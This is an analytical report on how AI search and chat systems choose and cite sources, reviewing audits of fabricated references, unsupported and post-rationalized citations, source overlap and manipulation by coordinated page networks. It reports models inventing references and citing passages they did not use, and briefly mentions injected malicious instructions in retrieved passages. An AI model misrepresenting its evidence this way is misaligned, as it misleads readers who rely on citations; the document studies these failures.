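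The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation and accept that this may have overstated the problem, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. They also say that chatbots work by default from training data, not current information. A model that has to produce references from training data is more likely to invent them than one that has just retrieved the pages.

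Newer models still invent references. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026), the share of fabricated references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. A chatbot can avoid inventing references by giving fewer, but then readers have less to check.

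Retrieval reduces the need to invent a source, but the cited source may still not support the answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), a paper on health misinformation, cites SourceCheckup's finding that medical answers with working links were not always fully supported by their sources, even when the model used retrieval.

None of these audits covers Google's AI Overviews, which many people see without choosing to use an answer system. Results for Gemini are a poor substitute, because even Google's search features can differ from one another.

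### How citations fail, and what a reader can detect

In *Prompt matters*, a 2024 evaluation of chatbot answers about a urological condition, two reviewers checked whether each cited source was real and whether it contained the information. This gave four combinations, including one in which the link led to the wrong source but that source still contained the information. Distinguishing five kinds of failure is more useful for a reader deciding what to check.

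| Failure | What the reader finds | Effort needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | An error page, or a reference that no search can find | Seconds for a link, a few minutes for a printed reference |
| Dead link | An error page | Seconds to notice, longer to find an archived copy |
| Real source without the claim | A working page, often on the right subject | Seconds if the claim contains a rare name or number, otherwise a full reading |
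| Overstated claim | A passage that nearly matches the answer | A careful comparison of the wording |
| Correct quotation of a bad source | A passage that matches the answer | A second, independent source |

A citation can lead to an error page because the source was invented or because a real source's address no longer works. In the Tow Center test, Grok 3 received 200 prompts and gave 154 citations that led to error pages. Columbia Journalism Review describes such links as fabricated or broken. Seo and colleagues found that between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations were unreachable, depending on the model. In one case, a model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, a real and excellent source, at an address that had stopped working months earlier. A reader who reaches an error page should therefore search for the title before concluding that the system invented the source.

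A reader may need to read a whole page to be sure it lacks a claim, because the page may word the claim differently. This is harder with long reports and paywalled articles. Still, Seo and colleagues found that in 24.5% of all citations, or about four in five of the failures, the page supported none of the claim. People who opened those links and read the pages would have had a good chance of noticing.

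Overstated claims are more likely to get past a quick check. One product that Liu and colleagues tested stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet outside our solar system. But the NASA page it cited described the first time researchers had used Webb to confirm an exoplanet. A reader who searched the page for "exoplanet" and "first" would find both words and might stop checking.

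If the source itself is wrong, as with EBSCO's date, the reader needs a second, independent source and has to judge which is better. Checking that the system reported its sources correctly doesn't show whether it chose good ones.

Some problems fall outside these five. Readers can see at a glance whether a statement has a citation, but they may not notice when one is missing. A link may also lead to a copy of an article on another site, which the toolkit accompanying the EBU and BBC report lists as an attribution error. This matters to the publisher, but a reader can still check the claim against an accurate copy.

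### Why the headline rates are not comparable

Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that 25.5% of citations failed to support their statement, and Seo and colleagues found in 2026 that 30.6% did. The two audits differ in nearly everything that affects this rate, so the higher figure doesn't show that citations became worse.

| Audit | Systems | Unit | What the headline counts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
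| Liu and colleagues | Four search products, early 2023 | Citation | 25.5% did not support their sentence | People |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Eight search products, February 2025 | Answer | Over 60% misidentified an article | People |
| Tiller and colleagues | Five chatbots, February 2025 | Answer | 49.6% could mislead a patient | Two experts |
| EBU and BBC | Four free assistants, 2025 | Answer | 45% had a significant issue of any kind | Journalists |
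| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Search and deep research products, 2025 | Citation | 20–60% were inaccurate | Model |
| Seo and colleagues | Ten models through APIs, March–April 2026 | Citation | 30.6% had tangential support or none | Model |

A failure rate can be several times higher when counted per answer than when counted per citation. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 13.1% of citations, but on the same questions 62.9% of its answers contained at least one failure, because it gave an average of 12.7 citations per answer. If every answer had 12.7 citations and failures were independent, about 83% of answers would contain a failure. The lower observed rate suggests that failures cluster in certain answers, although uneven numbers of citations would also reduce it.

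The results also depend on the choice of questions, and none of these three studies used a random sample of what people ask. Tiller and colleagues picked topics prone to misinformation, and the Tow Center set a task that suits a conventional search engine. Seo and colleagues wanted subjects on which companies have a motive to influence the advice, so they left out forums where questions have a single correct answer, such as mathematics.

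Auditors also differ in how they treat missing evidence. The Tow Center test counted fabricated web addresses against a product. Seo and colleagues excluded pages they couldn't download and answers without citations from their failure rates. Under their rule, a model that gave citations only when they were very likely to be correct would have a low failure rate, even if most of its answers had no citations.

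Comparisons within one audit are safer, because the systems are tested on the same questions by the same judge. Comparisons between repeat audits by the same organisation are also safer. The BBC found significant issues in 51% of answers to questions about its own news in February 2025, and ASIS International gives the comparable figure from the later EBU study as 37%. This is fairly good evidence that answers improved over a few months, though from a poor starting point. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

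## Did the system use the source it cites?

Audits of citation support check whether a cited page supports a sentence. They can't show whether the model used that page to write the sentence, because a model can produce a statement from memory and then link to a page that happens to agree. A reader who opens the link can't tell whether the model used the page either.

### What makes a citation faithful

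Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited document is one that the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

The audits by Liu and colleagues and the later audits that followed them test only the second condition. The third is much harder to test. According to Wallat and colleagues, it implies, among other things, that if somebody changed the relevant information in the document, the model should either change its statement or base it on something else, such as another document or its memory.

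Wallat and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?" Suppose the system retrieves two documents. Document 1 says the capital is Berlin, and Document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from Document 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. But nearly every language model has learned this fact in training. If the model answers "Berlin" from memory and then cites Document 1 because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The researchers call this post-rationalization. A model could also cite Document 2 merely because it contains the word "Berlin", but a reader who opened that link would see that it doesn't support the answer.

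The first two answers are identical, so nobody can tell them apart by comparing answer and source. Wallat and colleagues think a model answering from memory should cite itself or give no citation.

### Citations that come after the answer

Some systems write the answer first and find citations afterwards. In one design, the model answers from memory and the system then searches for pages that support the answer. In another, the model reads retrieved pages and writes an answer without citations, and a second search finds pages to attach. Wallat and colleagues consider both unfaithful by design. The citation step looks for pages that match a finished sentence, so a match doesn't show how the model produced that sentence. The second search may happen to find a page the model used, but the system doesn't check whether the model used it.

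However, some methods for adding citations afterwards analyse signals from inside the model as it wrote the answer, such as its attention patterns (*C²-Cite*, 2026). These methods at least examine the process that produced the answer, although they may misinterpret it.

Unfaithful citations can still be useful. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citations written along with the text to citations added afterwards. They used four datasets and mostly Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Two expert annotators found that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of outputs when the citations were added afterwards, and in 69% when the model wrote them along with the text. The results varied by task. On a dataset of short factual claims, citations written along with the text scored 94% for correctness and those added afterwards scored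 75%, but those added afterwards covered far more of the expected sources.

A model that writes citations along with its answer may have used the sources it cites, but the position of the citations doesn't prove it. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to find what causes it to cite. They gave the model questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied intermediate numbers from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation or to end the sentence.

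Much of the decision to cite depended on a shallow match between the document and the question, such as both containing the word "Uganda". The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the parts that mattered most. This suggests the model may choose a citation partly independently of the answer. But Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't establish how much the two processes overlap. They also studied only one small model, mostly with one document at a time.

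### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues devised a test that doesn't require looking inside the model. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it in September 2026 and give an example about the film *The Dark Knight*:

1. They gave a model five retrieved passages and asked who plays the Joker. It named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him.
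2. They copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4. This was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and it mentioned neither Ledger nor the film.
3. They asked the question again. The model still named Ledger but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there and still supported the answer.

A model that chose its citations by meaning would have had no reason to switch. The four words don't even complete the claim.

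Wallat and colleagues ran the original test on Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model for retrieval-augmented generation. They planted short phrases, averaging two to four tokens (words or parts of words), in documents. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 55% when the original answer had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but had not cited it.

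The paper's headline claim that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness comes from the last condition. The figure is a share of planted trials in the worst of three conditions, though the wording suggests that more than half of Command R+'s ordinary citations were unfaithful. It also appears to leave out trials in which the model did not repeat the planted phrase. The 12% figure, for example, is 116 out of 936, although that condition had 1,344 questions. The relevant documents may also have already contained related facts, which would make citing them after the change less absurd than citing the cartoon.

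### What the control changes

Khan and Bhuyan point out that the original test had no control. A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so they subtract one rate from the other:

Attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The second term is zero for relevant passages that the model had not cited, because removing the four words restores the original input. Khan and Bhuyan set the model to give the same answer to the same input. The random condition needed new runs because it brings in a passage from another question. Without planted words, models cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

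The control matters most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan picked these passages because the answer cited them, so the citation rate without planting was 100%. With planting, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in the new answer in 79–90% of cases, which therefore doesn't show that planting caused the citations. This doesn't discredit the original 55%, because Wallat and colleagues looked for citations attached to the planted statement.

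Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their main results are for passages that the model retrieved but did not cite.

| Dataset | Passages from | Cited sentences tested | Citations that moved | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 371 | 52 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 29 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 64 | 14.8% |
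| RAGTruth | Web pages | 864 | 25 | 2.9% |

They summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, which fits two of the datasets but overstates the rate on QAMPARI, which was one in eleven. They don't know why the rate on RAGTruth was so low, but it could be because its passages come from the wider web or because its answers are longer.

Both studies used Natural Questions, with a result of 57% in one and 14.0% in the other. The difference isn't evidence that models have improved, because the studies used different models and chose the planted words differently, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every trial, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the answer.

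Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other teams had trained from the same Qwen model. Those teams used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, and gave the reward mainly for correct final answers. This training didn't noticeably teach the agents to rely on their sources and cite them properly. Across the four datasets, the agents' rates differed from the base model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points. The only statistically significant difference was for the worse, with R-Search's rate 3.0 points higher on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, so it could have missed a small improvement. A large improvement would have been surprising, because a model that attaches the wrong citation to a correct answer still earns the full reward.

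### How far these rates can be trusted

All four models in the newer study have 7 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. Each received five fixed passages and could not search, which may have affected the three agents that had learned to answer by searching repeatedly. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions sample, compared with 30% for the base model, so the two were scored on somewhat different questions. Neither study tested a deployed product such as ChatGPT or Perplexity.

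Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that their results could also mean the model was following instructions when it cited the altered passage. The prompt required it to use only the passages, and after the planting, the altered passage did contain words from the answer. The researchers suggest checking a sample of the flagged cases by hand, but have not done so.

A more basic problem is that the test measures how easily a citation moves, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. If the model took Ledger's name from passage 1 in the first run, its original citation was faithful, but the test still counts a failure when the citation moves. Conversely, a model that produces "Berlin" from memory and always cites Document 1 passes the test with an unfaithful citation. So the Qwen model's true rate of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower than one in seven. The test is still good evidence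 that these models sometimes choose citations by matching words.

### Removing passages and measuring the change

If a passage influenced a statement, removing the passage should make the model less likely to produce that statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turn this idea into a score for every sentence that the model received:

1. Remove a random half or so of the sentences, and compute the probability that the model would still write the original statement.
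2. Repeat this with other random selections, 32 times or more.
3. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from which sentences were present.

The formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where p is the probability of the statement, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was missing. The weight wᵢ is that sentence's score, and b is a constant. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, two of the 98 sentences did most of the work, and 32 removals were enough to find them.

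For example, suppose removing DW's sentence about the Eiffel Tower lowers the probability of "15 May" from 90% to 30%. The left side of the formula then falls by about 3, which is a large effect. If removing Document 1 lowers the probability of "Berlin" only from 99% to 98.9%, the left side falls by about 0.1, so the answer hardly depends on the document.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. It matched or beat the alternatives at finding sentences whose removal changed the answer. When passages contained malicious instructions meant to take over the answer, the method ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

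A high score is evidence that a passage influenced the statement, but the passage may not support it. If the model misread a sentence, the method should point to that sentence, which helps a developer find the mistake. *ContextCite* therefore tests Wallat and colleagues' third condition, but somebody still has to check the second.

A low score is harder to interpret, because when the document and the model's memory both contain the answer, removing the document may change almost nothing, even if the model used it the first time. Van Dort and Heuss argue that the only way to settle whether a citation is faithful is to examine the model's internals. That seems too strong for cases where removing a passage changes the answer, but they may be right about cases like Berlin.

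Few outsiders can use this method on a commercial product, because the tester must control which passages the model receives and see the probability it assigns to a fixed text. ChatGPT's users can't do either. A developer could use the method but would have to run the model dozens of extra times.

### Interfaces that return exact quotations

Another approach is to make the source easier to check. Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers, splits each document into sentences, and Claude's answer points to the sentences that back each claim. The software then copies those sentences from the document, so the reader sees the original wording instead of the model's version. If a document contains "The grass is green" and Claude answers "green", the response includes that sentence and its exact position.

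Anthropic guaranteed in the May 2026 text of *Citations* that each citation would contain a valid pointer to the supplied documents. This rules out invented quotations and sources, but it doesn't ensure that the quoted sentence supports the claim. Anthropic also warns developers who extract data that a value may come back without a citation.

Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with an earlier version of this idea, called Deterministic Quoting, in which software also copies the quotations from the source. Willison says it gives fairly robust protection against invented details but took complex code to build.

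A developer can also restrict the model as it writes, because it may otherwise put quotation marks around words that appear nowhere in the retrieved text. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that, while the model is quoting, allows only words that continue an unbroken passage from the source, so the quotation always matches the source exactly.

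*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) builds the whole answer from exact quotations of research papers. This prevents invented sentences, but the system can still choose the wrong quotations. The paper compares the words that different models selected with those that researchers had highlighted. The best model had an F1 score of 53.6 out of 100. Part of the shortfall may reflect disagreement about what is relevant, and the test used only 100 passages for 20 artificial queries.

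An exact quotation establishes where the quoted words came from, but the model may still have chosen them because of what it had already learned. For example, if a model has learned that the Eiffel Tower opened on 31 March and retrieves pages from both EBSCO and DW, it could quote EBSCO accurately because EBSCO's page gives the same date.

### Does faithfulness matter if the source supports the claim?

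Fok and Weld's argument suggests that, for a single answer the reader can check, it matters little whether the system used the source it cites. People often write down something they know and look up a reference afterwards, and nobody objects if the reference is good. Requiring a system to cite the source it used could even make citations worse. A model that learned a fact from a marketing blog would have to cite the blog, even if a government page confirming the fact would help the reader more.

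The planting test is weaker evidence against this view than it first appears. The cartoon summary never says that Ledger played the Joker in the film, so a careful reader would reject the citation, though Khan and Bhuyan worry that a reader would open the summary, find the words and be reassured. The test doesn't count the difficult cases, in which the page fully supports the statement.

When a system answers from memory and then searches for a source, the main danger is that it looks only for pages that agree. Suppose one page in ten gives the same wrong date for an event. A system that takes the date from a random page will be wrong 10% of the time. If a system instead starts with that wrong date from memory and searches 20 pages for support, the chance that it finds at least one page that agrees is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, assuming errors on the pages are independent. A reader who opens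 the link will see the page that supports the answer but not the pages that contradict it.

Requiring faithful citations is one remedy, but not the only one. A system that started from memory but also looked for pages that disagreed would often catch the wrong date, even though its citations would be unfaithful. For a single answer, a fair search for evidence seems more important than whether the system found the source before writing the sentence.

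Whether a system used the source it cites matters more when facts change. If a model takes a drug dose from the current guidance, its answer will change when the guidance does. If it repeats an old dose from its training data and cites an old page that agrees, the page will support the answer, but the patient will get outdated advice. A reader may notice this by checking the page's date, but not by checking only its wording.

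Whether the system used the source it cites also matters to people who have to find the cause of a mistake. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to make it. A lawyer who wants to know whether a generated document follows local law needs sources that support it, whether or not the model used them. Someone who wants to know why the document contains an error needs the sources that caused it. The paper is mainly about causes in the training data, but the distinction also applies to retrieved pages, because correcting a web page won't fix an error that came from what the model learned in training.

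Finally, the argument that support is enough depends on the reader being able to recognise it. Wallat and colleagues mention legal and medical documents, where that may take expert knowledge. Van Dort and Heuss are especially concerned about people who rely on AI because they can't get specialist help. A patient who can't follow a clinical trial report may take the link to it as a sign that the answer came from the trial.

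## Which sources did the system consider, and which did it leave out?

Suppose an answer says that the Eiffel Tower opened to the public on 31 March 1889 and cites only EBSCO. The search may have missed DW's page, which gives the more plausible May date. Or the system may have found the page and then either discarded it or passed it to the model, which didn't use it. The reader sees the same citation list in all three cases.

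### Pages found and pages cited

Systems cite only some of the pages they retrieve, so a page can influence an answer without getting a link. The planting test suggests that a page can also get a link without influencing the answer.

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages in each system's search log with the pages it cited. It used 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, collected by LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o models seemed to cite nearly everything they found, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trimmed the logs. One sign of this is that 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages that weren't in its log, although the model may have remembered some of those addresses from training.

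The paper calls the uncited pages a sign of "exploitation" of publishers. This assumes that the model used every page in the log, but no one can tell from the log whether it did. If the model didn't use a page, there was no reason to cite it.

In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the ChatGPT website itself between March and July 2026. They recorded the data that ChatGPT's servers sent while producing each answer, including pages the answer did not cite. The table combines their results with those from Strauss and colleagues and from Chen and Koudas's API replay.

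| System | Study | Pages retrieved | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o search models, 2025 | Strauss and colleagues | 2 (in a possibly trimmed log) | 2 |
| Gemini models, 2025 | Strauss and colleagues | 4 | 0 |
| Perplexity Sonar models, 2025 | Strauss and colleagues | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 nano through the API, 2026 | Chen and Koudas | 26 | 3 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, 2026 | Jiang and colleagues | 23 | 7 |
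| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, 2026 | Jiang and colleagues | 74 | 8 |

The 2025 figures are medians and the 2026 figures are averages. Jiang and colleagues also count supporting pages attached to a cited reference, even if ChatGPT doesn't display them separately, so readers may see fewer links than the table shows.

Critics often study ChatGPT through OpenAI's API because it is easier to automate. Jiang and colleagues tested this approach by sending the same 80 questions to the API and to Google Search. Together, the two returned only 26–28% of the pages that the ChatGPT website had cited over 20 runs, and about half of the sites. An API audit can therefore give a rough idea of which sites ChatGPT favours, but it does not reliably show which pages its users see.

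### Does presentation affect which page gets cited?

Highly ranked pages get more citations. In Chen and Koudas's replay, ChatGPT's model cited 43.8% of the pages its search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. But search engines try to rank better pages higher, so the ranking itself may not cause the citations.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, designed an experiment to separate a page's presentation from its content:

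1. A GPT-5.4 agent searched the web to answer 129 everyday questions, and the researchers saved everything it had read.
2. For 113 of these questions, they selected two pages that the same search had returned and that supported the same fact. They made the selection without seeing the rankings or the citations.
3. They produced two versions of one page in each pair. One version used continuous paragraphs, and the other used headings and lists or tables. Both were supposed to contain the same facts and be of similar length.
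4. They put each version back into the saved record, with the two pages in either order, and had the model write the final answer again. Everything else in the record stayed the same.

The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the paragraph version (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84), but the total number of citations in the answer didn't rise. The chance that the model cited the page at all rose by 4.5 percentage points, but the interval ran from −1.4 to +10.4, so the true effect could be zero. A well-structured page may get three links in an answer where it would otherwise have had two, which makes it look more important without adding evidence.

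The two versions also differed somewhat in wording, so the layout may not explain the whole effect. Selvam and Ghosh tried changing only the layout, but the results were unstable.

Page order affected citations less than the raw citation rates suggest. The agent cited 85.1% of pages that first appeared in first place and 42.8% of those in fifth. Swapping the two pages in a pair changed the chance of a citation by only 7.9 percentage points, and a second test on separate data found no change. A swap doesn't necessarily move a page from fifth place to first, so its effect isn't directly comparable with the gap between those two rates. Chen and Koudas found a larger effect in the small model behind their ChatGPT replay, which cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first of eight and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such preference.

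### How much do different products' sources overlap?

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 11,500 queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. They compared the sources using Jaccard similarity:

J = pages in both lists / different pages in the two lists combined

Similarity here is the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. The average was 0.18 for AI Overviews and the first page of Google Search, 0.16 for Gemini and Google Search, and 0.11 for AI Overviews and Gemini. Each list had about nine pages, and two lists of nine that share three have a similarity of 3/15, or 0.2, so an Overview typically shared fewer than three pages with the ordinary results below it.

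In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical questions, AI Overviews and the top five ordinary results shared 6,412 of their 31,688 sources, or 20%, which is close to Grossman and colleagues' result. The Overviews cited 44.4% of the top five results, but that percentage leaves out the many other pages they cited.

Two lists can have little overlap without either being bad, because the web often has many adequate pages on a subject. Grossman and colleagues found that Google and Bing had less in common (0.14) than Google Search and AI Overviews did (0.23), on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list.

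More seriously, a product may leave out a whole group of good sources without telling readers. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters, the New York Times and *Nature*, although Google Search and AI Overviews had each used them for at least 20 queries. All 21 blocked Google-Extended, a crawler setting that lets sites keep their content out of Gemini's training and its sourced answers. Google discloses how the setting works, but a reader of a single Gemini answer has no reason to suspect that the BBC was unavailable. AI Overviews also cited sites with this block less often, even though Google says the setting doesn't affect AI Overviews. Grossman and colleagues don't explain the difference.

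AI Overviews and Gemini also relied less on popular sites than Google Search did. The top source came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in Google Search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Popularity is only a rough guide to quality, since a specialist site may well be the better source.

### Which websites do the products rely on?

For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) used the ordinary user interfaces of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to ask 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 websites.

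The Gini index measures how concentrated the citations are. It is 0 if every website receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a few websites receive nearly all of them. The measured index was 0.68, which is what it would be if an answer system cited nine websites once each and a tenth website 32 times.

The range of sources was wider than that index suggests, as the 25 most cited websites received only 23.8% of all citations. The index is high largely because the products cited 59.1% of the websites only once. In the ten-website example, removing the nine rarely cited sites would lower the index to 0, even though the system would then be relying on a single site. The Gini index is therefore best read together with the number of websites and the largest site's share of citations. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that Baidu's citations were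 more concentrated than those in Google's Chinese-language overviews on both the index and the largest share. Baidu's index was 0.895, compared with 0.500 for Google's, and its most cited host received 27.1% of citations, compared with 6.6% for Google's.

Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (*Sources of Truth*, 2026) audited mental-health answers from the free versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity and from Google's AI Overviews in June and July 2026. They collected 1,140 answers with 15,942 citations. Ten websites received 43.6% of the citations in the English answers. That is a much higher concentration than in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, but some of it was inevitable because the researchers asked only 20 English questions, many times each, on one broad subject.

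Government sites and commercial health sites each received 22.6% of the English citations, and academic sources received 21.6%. The commercial share rose to 33.7% for questions about medication, its highest for any type of question. Adding "List your Sources." to a question changed each source type's share by at most about two percentage points, so asking for sources is not a good way to get better ones.

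The language of the question had a larger effect. On the same three questions, ChatGPT gave an average of 17.5 citations in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana. A third of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese answers had no citations. AI Overviews gave no citations in 30% of the Hindi answers, while Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 citations in each of the seven languages. A user who writes in Twi may therefore have far fewer citations to check than someone using the same product in English.

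### How many cited pages did AI write?

Allaham and Diakopoulos also ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. They could extract text from 19,154 of the 26,266 pages, and Pangram classed about 16% of those as AI-generated. The rate was highest for pages cited by Copilot, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%.

To test the detector Pangram for false alarms, the researchers gave it 200 texts written by people, and it classified all of them correctly. By the formula for spot checks, that result puts a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on the false-alarm rate, which is too low to explain most of the 16%. But the test texts were research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles from before 2022. Pangram may make more mistakes on other kinds of pages, or on text that a person wrote and then polished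 with AI. The researchers also checked 200 of the flagged pages for a statement that the publisher had used AI, and found none.

Missed AI text seems to be the bigger problem. Pangram missed 31.4% of 105 recent articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If all 105 were AI-generated, and Pangram missed the same share of AI-generated pages among those cited, the true figure would be about 23% (16 / 0.686). Both assumptions are uncertain, but the estimate supports Allaham and Diakopoulos's view that 16% is more likely too low than too high.

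If an AI-generated page contains a mistake, another system could cite that page as evidence. A reader who opens the link would find support for the claim and might not realise that no person had checked it. AI-generated pages can be accurate, and the audit didn't check whether these were.

### What happens when a user repeats the question?

Jiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT each question 20 times. Across the 20 runs, ChatGPT 5.5 Instant retrieved an average of 132 different pages per question. Of these, 44.5% appeared in only one run and 7.7% in at least 14 of the 20 runs. The websites varied less from run to run than the pages did, which suggests that ChatGPT often found a different page on the same site.

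Chen and Koudas found that the pages cited in two API runs on the same day overlapped by 15%. Grossman and colleagues found Google's products more stable. Two simultaneous runs had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.78 for Google Search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

Small changes in a query's wording affected AI Overviews most. Grossman and colleagues edited queries, for example by replacing "what is" with "what's". On the measure that gives more weight to top results, the sources for the original and edited queries had a similarity of 0.49, compared with 0.69 for two runs of an unchanged query. Gemini's similarity barely fell, from 0.52 to 0.50. When an Overview's sources changed more, its wording usually did too, but the researchers did not test whether its conclusions changed.

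Part of the variation comes from the model rather than the search. When Selvam and Ghosh had the model answer again from an identical record, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a page changed. A critic who asks a question only once and concludes that a product "ignores" a source may therefore be mistaking a chance omission for a pattern.

Chance also affects rankings of the sources a product cites most. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) reports that across 200 queries about running gear on OpenAI's SearchGPT, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of citations and Runner's World about 6.0%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (5.5–12.5% and 4.0–8.0%), so another sample could easily put Runner's World first. Sielinski works for IQRush, which sells such measurements, though his warning would make them harder to market as precise.

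### Can outsiders influence the choice?

Website owners have tried to rank higher in search engines for decades. Many now also try to get AI systems to cite them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Consultants often recommend adding a block of frequently asked questions. When Chen and Koudas compared pages across websites, pages with such a block received 18.1% more citations, but the advantage disappeared when they compared pages on the same website. The most cited websites used these blocks more often, so the difference came from the popularity of the sites rather than from the blocks.

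Pages that closely matched the questions people ask were cited more often. A title that matched one standard deviation better was associated with 14.1% more citations, and a better-matching paragraph with 15.5% more. A close match can help readers if the page answers the question well, but a sales page can match a question as closely as an impartial one.

Operators disclose little about how their systems select sources. OpenAI mentions "multiple factors", and Google says its AI features use the ordinary Search ranking. Yet when Chen and Koudas ran Gemini's own search queries through Google, 93% of the pages Gemini cited were missing from the top 50 results. They tested Gemini's API, not AI Overviews, so the finding doesn't disprove Google's statement. But it means that a website owner or critic can't use the public ranking to predict what Gemini will cite.

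Coordinated publishing is more worrying than editing a single page. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a network that places pages to influence AI answers. All nine AI assistants tested, including ChatGPT and several Chinese products, cited pages that might belong to the network. The network accounted for 4.5% of all cited pages under the strictest rule for deciding which pages belonged to it, and 20% under the loosest. For ChatGPT alone, the figures were 0% and 16%, so the evidence that it cited the network is fairly weak.

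A page from such a network may still be accurate, but five apparently separate "best product" lists from one network are no stronger evidence than a single list. Readers can't easily tell which sources are independent, so the advice to look for a second, independent source becomes harder to follow.

A false page can also influence an answer when better pages are available. Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua before it took place. Google's AI Overview named Paul as the winner and cited several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained that claim. This can happen by accident, but someone who wanted to spread a false claim could exploit the same weakness. OpenAI's description of its ranking is too brief to show how well ChatGPT screens out such pages.

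Advertising creates another possible conflict of interest. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. At least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited carried display advertising, and Google's own sponsored results sometimes appeared above the Overview. Neither fact is evidence that anyone paid for a citation. Users can see the advertisements, but a citation is only a link, so they can't tell from it whether a company paid for the page's content.

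### What can a user test, and what would need a full trace?

A user can repeat the question in a new chat, rephrase it, or try it in another product. If the answer stays the same while the sources change, it probably doesn't depend on one unusual page, though all the systems may have learned the same mistake in training. If the answer changes, the user has reason to check the sources more closely. The user can also ask for evidence against the answer, because a neutral rewording may lead the system to search for the same view again.

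Running a question several times is better than running it once. If the runs are independent, a page that appears in one answer in five has a 33% chance of being absent from all five runs, and about a 4% chance of being absent from all 14 runs. Even if DW's page were absent from all 14, that wouldn't show whether the search had missed it or the model had left it out.

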